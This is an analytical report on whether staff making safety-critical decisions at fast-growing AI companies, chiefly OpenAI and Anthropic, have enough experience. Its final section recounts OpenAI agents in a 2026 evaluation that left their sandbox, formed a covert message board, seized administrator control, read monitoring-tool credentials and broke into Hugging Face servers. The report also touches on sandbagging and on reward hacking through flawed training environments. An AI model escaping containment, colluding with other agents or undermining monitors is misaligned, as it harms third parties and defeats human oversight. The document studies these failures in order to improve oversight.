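# Competence of staff making safety-critical decisions in rapidly growing AI organisations

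## Which decisions are safety-critical and who makes them

Some employees at companies that build advanced AI models make safety-critical decisions, meaning judgements that, if wrong, can lead to serious harm to people or to systems outside the company. OpenAI made one on the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests had shown marked gains in programming and hacking by an unreleased model named Astra. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", as it reported the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards during development, before any customer can use it. If OpenAI had wrongly ruled out Critical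 capabilities that night, staff would have been working on Astra with weaker protection than its abilities called for. After more testing, OpenAI classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Older industries have long had to ask who is fit to make safety-critical decisions. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out. AI companies have had far less time. OpenAI began about a decade ago as a nonprofit research laboratory, and the release of ChatGPT set off a commercial race among companies that are still writing their rules as they grow.

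### The main kinds of decision

Staff make the first of these decisions during evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, often before release. OpenAI tests a version of a model that almost never refuses a request, and gives it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the test can itself be dangerous. The decision to stop it usually falls to the researcher running it or to on-call staff, who are assigned to answer alerts at a given hour and can act or pass the matter on. They need to know what a normal run looks like, and enough computer security to notice when a model has got out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it is supposed to work in. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since cut off its training of frontier models from the live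 internet.

Classifying a model's dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with Astra, is work for specialists in evaluation and in the danger concerned. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Its automated tests have preset thresholds that indicate when a model may have become dangerous, but the company bases the final classification on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompting may bring out more. It also studies sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. Whoever classifies a model therefore needs a rare combination of subject knowledge, such as how a laboratory grows a pathogen or how an intruder moves through a network, and knowledge of measurement, including how a reassuring score can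 be wrong.

A senior executive normally decides whether to release a model. The executive has to judge the residual risk, the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, and so whether those safeguards will hold. This includes judging whether users can trick the model into answering what it should refuse, and whether monitors will catch a malicious customer before the harm is done. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that the company admits the change publicly and that its protection stays stronger than the competitor's. Applying that clause well is harder, because the executive needs sound knowledge of another company's model and defences.

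A few people decide how to respond to an alert, and they have little time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of warnings. Staff first judge whether the event counts as a safety incident, then rate its severity, notify the right teams and, if necessary, contain it. Escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority or more relevant knowledge, helps only if the person on duty recognises that the warning needs it.

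Reviewers read conversations that software has flagged, and a manager or lawyer will often make the final decision on whether to report a user to the police. The decision requires some skill in threat assessment, to tell a plan from a fantasy or a piece of fiction, and knowledge of privacy law and of what the police can do with a tip. A mistake can leave a dangerous person unreported or send officers to the home of someone harmless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists channels to law enforcement among its example safeguards, but the entry does not assign the decision to anyone.

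Grading model answers can be a safety-critical task. People who know a subject, or software built on their judgements, mark what a model has written, and the marks are used in both training and evaluation. A grader who has never worked in a laboratory cannot tell whether the model's advice on a failed cell culture would have rescued it. OpenAI had domain experts develop its biological evaluations, which cover a weapon's conception, acquisition, production and release, and include this kind of troubleshooting. One wrong mark matters little, but a grader who repeats an error throughout a test set can shift the score specialists use to classify the model, and therefore the information executives read before a release.

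### Competence, qualification and authority

Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience needed to make a particular decision well, shown in practice. It is specific to the decision, so an engineer who is expert at recognising network intrusions may be a beginner on questions about bacteria. Qualification is formal proof of training, such as a degree, licence or certificate. It is evidence of competence but can mislead, because someone with a new PhD in computer science may never have watched an attack unfold, while a self-taught security engineer with fifteen years of experience handling incidents may hold no certificate. Authority is the power to make a decision that others must follow.

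People often have expertise in a risk without authority over decisions about it, or the reverse. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, in July 2024. In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, reported that he had given up the post and become, in his own description, an intern on a team that works on healthcare uses of AI. He kept his knowledge of catastrophic risk but lost the position from which he could act on it, although a company spokesperson said that he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity. Authority without expertise is more common and less visible. A chief executive who approves a release has authority over a judgement about biological weapons that few chief executives could make unaided, while a biologist whom the company consults on the same release may have the degree and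 the experience but no vote.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule at OpenAI

Decision rights are the written rules on who may decide what and who only advises. OpenAI sets out its decision rights in an appendix to the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and its newer Frontier Governance Framework refers to that appendix.

Before release, each covered model goes through the automated tests, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews the report. It may find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may involve expert testing, consultations, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. This describes each way severe harm could occur, the protection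 against it, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for further evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. The matter then goes to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it may do | Knowledge that members must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Employees whom Leadership appoints for one-year terms, with a chair whom Leadership also appoints | Assess dangers and safeguards, and recommend | None stated |
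| OpenAI Leadership | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Make all final decisions and accept the remaining risk, with or without the group's advice | None stated |
| Board of directors, through its Safety and Security Committee | Directors | Review decisions and demand reports; the board may reverse a decision | None stated |

Under the framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a release by withholding its advice. Its chair settles disagreements within the group. Members may serve again, and OpenAI presents the one-year terms as a balance between continuity and fresh views. Outsiders cannot judge how well that balance works because the framework does not name the members. The spokesperson who answered Obsolete in April 2025 named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and described her as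 in effect running all of the governance work, including the calls on which safeguards were necessary. By that account, the group did much of the judging as well as advising, so its members' knowledge matters more than the word "advisory" suggests.

One former employee wrote to the newsletter that details of safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. The spokesperson maintained that the company's safety practices remained rigorous. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which supplies the group with evidence, in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

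The group may ask independent specialists for an opinion but does not have to. OpenAI notes that these specialists need not be AI experts, since their value lies in fields such as biology. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, which *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) described as an advisory body of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. Such a council could help with a case like Astra but would have less to offer on a pathogen.

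The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. O'Brien (2025), an Associated Press reporter, wrote in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...* that the committee, then four people, had the authority to halt releases. But in the same article its chair, Zico Kolter, described a weaker power to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee's standing has grown, at least formally. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024, and in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure as a profit-making company.

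Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI described his research as mainly on AI safety, alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) and the robustness of classifiers. The committee's other early members have backgrounds further from AI research. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*, a 2024 report from the committee's first weeks, also lists Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on evaluating advanced models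 for the US government. He keeps his government post but takes no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

Between them, these five people know a good deal about AI, cyber operations, business and law. None comes from biology or chemistry, one of the three areas of danger that OpenAI tracks, so the committee depends on others to explain those risks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of the company, told O'Brien that he thought Kolter was a good choice and was cautiously optimistic, provided the committee could hire its own staff. An independent check is a review by someone who does not share the assumptions, workload or incentives of the person being checked, and directors who rely wholly on the employees they oversee cannot provide much of one.

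These arrangements are changing. OpenAI stated in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 the company said that a rewrite was in progress, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and two weeks later it classed Astra as Critical. By November it had added checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal use and outside release, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. These changes give people more opportunities to stop a model, but the company's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a model could pass a stage without the group's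 review.

### How the frameworks of twelve companies compare

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several smaller developers have published safety frameworks too. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI rated twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They gave each company a score on every criterion and recorded their reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

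Decision-making falls under governance, along with advisory and challenge functions, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would score 75%, and this 55-point gap is the widest in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest the gap is widest here because governance can borrow from precedents in other industries, while much of the science of analysing AI risk is still immature. If they are right, the low governance scores are the easiest to raise.

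On decision rights, they found that most companies reserve wide discretion. Phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" qualify even commitments to pause development, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. OpenAI's appendix is clearer about who decides. The chief executive does, and the board may reverse the decision. However, the appendix does not include a senior person whose job is to challenge the chief executive on risk.

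Few frameworks provide for a dedicated executive risk officer, a post that many banks have, and the study's median score on this item was 0%. Anthropic received 75% for the only detailed description of a comparable role, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati technology group, each received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% on internal audit, in which employees outside the team concerned check whether it followed the rules. Stelling and colleagues argue that in other industries these mechanisms help to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

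The percentages measure whether a commitment appears in a published text, so a firm with good practices but a thin document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what a company does, that they did not judge the quality of the commitments and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria are partly the group's own, since they derive from a 2025 risk-management proposal and Siméon Campos is an author of both that proposal and this study. These limits do not undermine the group's narrower claim that an outsider who reads the frameworks often cannot predict what a company will decide, or tell afterwards whether it did what it had committed to.

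### What the frameworks require decision-makers to know

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks states what the people who make safety-critical decisions must know. The company asks the Safety Advisory Group for "a diversity of perspectives" but requires no minimum experience in biology, security or evaluation for the group's members or chair, the chief executive's designee or the directors. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy new laws, sets no such requirements either. It does promise screening and regular training for staff, but only as a way to prevent leaks and sabotage by insiders. The 2025 ratings do not show whether other companies have such requirements, because none of the study's six governance headings is devoted to what decision-makers know.

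There are reasons for the frameworks not to specify how competent decision-makers must be. The dangers change with every generation of models, and a fixed list of credentials could exclude the people who understand the newest one. A company may also have demanding hiring standards that it never publishes. But OpenAI bases its classifications on holistic judgement, which an outsider cannot check as they could a mechanical rule. They have to trust the person making the judgement, and the frameworks give no standard for assessing that person.

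OpenAI comes closest to such a standard in the Preparedness Framework's examples of how it might test safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. In one example, an AI monitor watches the model and raises flags for human users. An empirical study could show that this works if people "with the relevant level of expertise" reliably understood the flags and acted on them before significant harm occurred. Such a study would test competence in the strict sense because it would measure how people respond to warnings. OpenAI gives it as an example and does not commit to running it.

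## How rapid hiring and reassignment reduce experience

Where a company sets no written standard for the people who make safety-critical decisions, their knowledge depends on what they knew when they joined and what they have learned on the job. Learning on the job takes time and usually requires help from a colleague who already knows the work. A company that grows quickly has less time to train each new person and fewer experienced colleagues to help them, however well it recruits.

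### The share of staff with a year's service

Suppose a company had N employees a year ago. Let a be the share of them who have since left, and let g be the factor by which headcount has grown, so that g is 2 for a company that doubled and 1.2 for one that grew by 20%. Of last year's staff, (1 − a) × N remain. The company now employs g × N people, and all the others joined within the past year. The share of staff with at least a year's service is therefore:

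share = (1 − a) / g

If an organisation's headcount doubles in a year and 15% of the previous year's staff leave, those who remain make up 42.5% of the new total (0.85 / 2). The other 57.5% are newcomers, about 1.35 for each experienced person. With the same departures and 20% growth, the experienced share is about 71%. Growth matters more than turnover in this example. If the organisation still doubled but cut departures from 15% to 5%, the experienced share would rise only to 47.5%. If it kept departures at 15% but grew by half, the share would be about 57%.

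| Growth in one year (15% of staff leave) | Share with a year's service | Newcomers per experienced colleague | Chance that two people picked at random are both newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 20% | 71% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Doubling | 42.5% | 1.35 | 33% |
| 2.7-fold | 31% | 2.2 | 47% |

The last column matters for on-call work. If a company that doubled fills two-person shifts without regard to length of service, a third of its shifts will have nobody who has been there a year. It can avoid this by pairing an experienced person with a newcomer on every shift. But the experienced staff, who have the most to teach, will then become the most tired, because each works 1.35 shifts for every shift a newcomer works, or 2.2 if the company grew 2.7-fold.

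The shortage ends soon after growth stops. If the company that doubled then spent a year hiring only to replace the 15% who left, the share would return to 85%.

### Mentoring, unwritten knowledge and knowing whom to ask

Mentoring suffers first because a shrinking group of experienced staff has to provide it. If each newcomer needs four hours a week of an experienced colleague's time, for example, mentoring takes up less than two hours of each experienced person's week at 20% growth. In a company that doubles, it takes up more than five hours, and at 2.7-fold growth almost nine, or more than a fifth of a forty-hour week. Experienced staff rarely have that much time to spare, so newcomers get less help or learn from people who arrived a few months before them.

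Much of what newcomers need to learn is not written down. An experienced evaluator knows which warnings a test system produces every day for harmless reasons, and which strange result turned out to be serious last time. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could cheat, and a person had to rule on each flag. Reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic attributes the strain to volume and does not say how long the reviewers had worked there, so the case does not prove that inexperience causes such errors.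 It does show how much can depend on one person's judgement of what a false alarm looks like. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which puts some of that judgement into writing.

Newcomers also do not know whom to ask. To escalate a problem, they need to know which colleague on another team built the system or has seen the same fault before, and in a company that has nearly tripled in a year, most people have never met that colleague. A directory gives names and job titles but seldom shows who understands a particular danger. A former OpenAI employee described this difficulty to Obsolete, complaining that it was hard to tell who was working on safety procedures, but blamed compartmentalised information rather than growth.

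AI use inside these companies may make the problem worse or better. Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from the company's share prospectus that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI-generated work. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Newcomers therefore have more code to understand and fewer chances to learn it by writing it themselves. But they can also ask Claude how a piece of code works, which relieves mentors of the easier questions.

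### Estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which took the figures from the prospectus the company filed on 26 October. This is a 5.6-fold increase in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year.

Revenue figures give a rough check. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) put revenue per employee over the previous twelve months at $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year before. It also gave revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206%, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. Adding roughly $0.2 billion for the last quarter of 2024, inferred from a quarterly comparison that Rai reported, gives $2.7 billion for the year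 to September 2025. Dividing this by $1.4 million suggests a workforce of 1,900 to 2,000 at that time, and so again about 2.7-fold growth over the following year.

An estimated 31% of Anthropic's employees on 30 September 2026 had worked there for at least a year. This assumes that 15% of staff had left, which is not a figure from the company. The share would be 37% if nobody had left and 28% if a quarter had. The 37% is an upper limit and the most reliable of these figures, because it doesn't depend on a guess about turnover. By the same reasoning, at most 18% of the staff were there at the end of 2024. Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), so fewer than 1% of today's employees worked there when it was that size.

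Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2024 and left about a year later, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, and that he was already among the longest-serving 30%. The formula gives a similar result. With threefold growth, the share of staff who have been there at least a year is 33% if nobody leaves and 30% if a tenth do. His numbers are round and describe mid-2025, so they are a weak guide to OpenAI now. If its headcount has doubled over the past year and 15% of staff left, the share would be 42.5%, and slower growth would make it higher.

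These estimates cover whole companies, whose teams grow at different rates. In September 2025, Anthropic planned to triple its workforce outside the United States that year and make its applied AI team five times as large (Business Standard, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). If a team grew fivefold in a year and 15% of its original members left, only 17% of the team would have at least a year's service. The share would be far higher in a small research group that hired two people. The estimates therefore cannot show how long the people who classify models or answer alerts have been in their posts. Companies would need to publish length of service by type of decision to show this.

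### Reassignment as a second route

A company can also lose experience without hiring anyone. An engineer who moves from a product team to a security team keeps three years of service but has no time in the new work. To count people with a year in their present role, the formula needs one more term:

share = (1 − a − m) / g

Here m is the share of last year's staff who are still at the company but have moved to different work. If headcount doubles in a year, 15% of last year's staff leave and 10% move, then 37.5% of current staff have at least a year in their role, compared with 42.5% if nobody had moved.

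In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection, and began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that roughly 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and from reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses the training environments. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

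Exit criteria of this sort measure whether a task is finished. Anthropic describes no training for the people it moved, no supervision by established security staff and no check on their competence, though it may have provided all of these without mentioning them. By contrast, it rebuilt the review process for its training environments and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use.

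The lack of training matters more for some tasks than others. The results Anthropic lists include fewer accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services that verify each other's identity. A good product engineer already has many of the skills for this work, and a colleague can test whether a connection is blocked. The same engineer has had less practice at deciding whether a strange log entry is a sign of an attack, and a mistake there may stay hidden for months.

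Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran for the company. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three such evaluations, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment. The company says that its internal security was not a contributing factor. Nothing in its account suggests that the transferred engineers caused the incidents, but extra staff can strengthen only the areas a company assigns them to.

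On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that it was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. Anthropic delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks, partly to allow time for the staffing changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither report mentions training or supervision for the people who moved, though reports this short could easily omit it.

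The move involves 100 people, less than 2% of Anthropic's workforce, so it barely changes any company-wide average, but it can sharply reduce the share of experienced staff on the teams that receive them. If 20 transfers join a monitoring team of 40, of whom 24 have done the work for a year, the experienced share drops from 60% to 40%, and the same 24 people have to train the arrivals while watching the models. The teams that lose people are also affected. Anthropic regards flawed training environments as a disproportionately large cause of misaligned behaviour, and reinforcement learning staff are among those who know the environments best. If they leave for a safety team, they bring that knowledge to the people who monitor models, but less of it remains on the teams where the flaws arise.

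An employee transferred from elsewhere in the company knows its systems and whom to call, but may know little about intrusions or pathogens. A recruit from a security firm understands intrusions but has yet to learn the company's systems and contacts. When a team receives many of both at once, its few established members have to teach both the specialist subject and how the company works.

### Evidence from car making and from injury records

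Executives in older industries have blamed fast growth for safety failures. In February 2010, after Toyota had recalled millions of cars over faults linked to unintended acceleration, its president, Akio Toyoda, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he feared the company had grown too quickly, and that it had pursued growth faster than it could develop its people and organisation.

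Toyoda's admission is credible because it was not in his interest and because Toyota was known for training its workers thoroughly. But it was an executive's judgement, not a measurement. He also told the committee that the company's traditional priorities of safety first, quality second and volume third had become confused, and his testimony does not show how much of the problem came from that and how much from a shortage of fully trained staff. American regulators, with help from NASA engineers, later found no electronic fault that explained the unintended acceleration. They pointed to pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, but did not trace either defect to inexperienced employees.

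Injury records give firmer evidence on a narrower question, whether people new to a job are injured more often. *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada* (Sara Morassaei, Curtis Breslin and colleagues, 2013) compared compensation claims for injuries that kept people off work between 1999 and 2008. Workers in their first month had about three times the claim rate of workers with more than a year in the job. An earlier Ontario study, *Trial by fire* (Breslin and Peter Smith, 2006), still found a higher risk in the first month after adjusting for workers' personal characteristics and workplaces. The pattern is therefore not simply a result of young people taking dangerous jobs.

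Rapid growth increases the share of staff in that first month. If 15% of staff leave each year, as assumed above, and hiring is spread evenly, about 3% of staff are in their first month at a company growing 20% a year, compared with about 9% at one growing 2.7-fold a year.

The comparison with AI companies is loose. Most of these injuries happened to the new workers themselves, often in physical work, where a mistake is obvious at once. An evaluator who misreads a test result may never learn of the error, and the harm falls on someone else. Without prompt feedback, the evaluator may improve more slowly than a machine operator, in which case a year's service would be weaker evidence of competence than it seems. Nobody has published comparable error rates for AI evaluators by length of service.

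### New specialists and old habits

Growth also brings in expertise that the company lacked. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health struggles. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In the formula she counts as a newcomer for a year, although few people have more experience in her subject. Hiring may be the only quick way for a company to get the expertise it needs in biology or threat assessment.

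This is a good objection, and it limits what length of service can measure. The formula counts local knowledge, which nobody can bring from outside, but not knowledge of a subject. Recruitment still does not necessarily make the industry as a whole more competent, because when Vallone moved, OpenAI lost the subject knowledge that Anthropic gained.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice for which it was known. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this a good dynamic on the whole, but worried that candidates who want to fit in may cite such practices because it helps them get the job. Sincere concern for safety may usefully make newcomers more willing to raise doubts, but it does not give them the skill to notice that something is wrong.

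Long service also carries risks. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, examined 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and performance. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome assessed in 32 of the evaluations, and better on every outcome in only one. Many of the evaluations tested whether doctors followed current standards, so the most likely explanation is that some kept to what they had learned in training after the standards changed. This finding is compatible with the Ontario injury records, because beginners improve quickly in their first months, while habits become outdated over decades.

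In AI, habits may become outdated much sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. An employee who learned in 2024 what a normal test looks like may be too relaxed about a model that can break out of its test environment.

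Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence for its cyber evaluations, the configuration of the test environment. It began the investigation that exposed this weakness only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox. New staff can sometimes prompt a company to re-examine its settled practices in the same way, provided that somebody who knows the system well has time to listen and can tell a fresh insight from a misunderstanding. That time is scarce when there are 2.2 newcomers for each experienced colleague.

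## How on-call staff judged the warnings at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI staff noticed warnings three times before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task on its own with software tools, and these agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox without open internet access. The fullest account of what staff knew is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Both are OpenAI's accounts of its own conduct, and they identify the staff involved only by function.

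### Late May: an internal team sees internet access

During a training run on 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

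OpenAI does not identify this team or report what it concluded, whom it told or whether it had the power to stop the training. The leaders who handled the next serious incident, in early July, did not know about the board.

The sighting mattered most to people who understood training. If a model earns a reward in reinforcement learning by improper means and nobody notices, it becomes more likely to use those means again. OpenAI found afterwards that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the model that later led the intrusion. A training specialist who heard about the board in late May could have asked whether the model was learning to use it, whereas a security engineer would more naturally have asked how to close the hole.

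### 27 June: on-call staff advise against stopping

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic check for open network connections, inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

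On most company networks a port sweep suggests an intruder, but the responders correctly traced this one to a test in which the model was supposed to hack. However, the model was supposed to attack the targets the test assigned to it, and it was sweeping OpenAI's own network.

The staff also did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the previous evening, which OpenAI did not discover until 5 July. Two days after the alert, agents ran their own code on the service for the first time. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders knew of the late May sighting either. If they had, they might have recognised that agents had been using the board for a month, not just in one test.

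OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else made the final decision. It does not name that person, describe what the researchers running the evaluation knew, or mention anyone asking a specialist in model behaviour. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the run, or had it and saw no reason to use it.

### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

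Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the shared service unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the software, the same day and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

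The responders handled the repair competently. They kept the evidence, closed the route they had found and warned the supplier. They also had the attention of people with authority, and the evaluations had already stopped. Keeping them stopped for another week would have required a reason to wait, but no urgent decision at night.

OpenAI writes that the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had known about the board for eight days, and the internal team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI does not explain why this knowledge did not reach those leaders, or who approved the restart.

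The repair held for less than two days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, and by that afternoon agents had built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Rebuilding the service did not remove any habits the model had learned.

### 8 to 20 July: intrusion and discovery

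The agents found Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems and ran code on 41 of its servers. METR and Redwood Research, a second outside group that studies AI safety, counted about 1,200 agents communicating on the board, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

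Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI had found a serious compromise of its own service during a hacking test, and some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI later found in its investigation that agents had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face in late May. It says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Still, anyone who knew about the May activity would have had good reason on 17 July to check whether the unknown agent was OpenAI's.

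OpenAI discovered the intrusion at Hugging Face while responding to a different attack, on its own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on that network, where agents were gaining more and more control. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a computing cluster. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the break-in on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

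### How a correct security finding can miss the danger

A security responder has to find out who is in the network, how they got in, what they reached and whether the way in is now closed. The first answer was reassuring on 27 June, because the activity came from the company's own test, and the last was reassuring on 5 July, because the team had closed the route it found.

Someone responsible for model behaviour would have asked what the agents were trying to do, whether training had rewarded them for it and whether they would try again by other means. That person would have taken little comfort from the fact that the agents belonged to the company. Agents that should have been isolated had found each other and were sharing what they learned, and repairing one service would not remove their reason for doing so. Security teams know that a human intruder who loses one way in will often look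 for another. The July responders may have applied that lesson less readily because they thought a test had exposed a software flaw.

Information about the evaluation would also have helped. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. The company had trained the research model to be highly persistent. A specialist who knew both facts could have predicted that some agents would look outside the sandbox for solutions, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board did come from the unsolved group. An engineer who answers a network alert has no obvious reason to know any of this.

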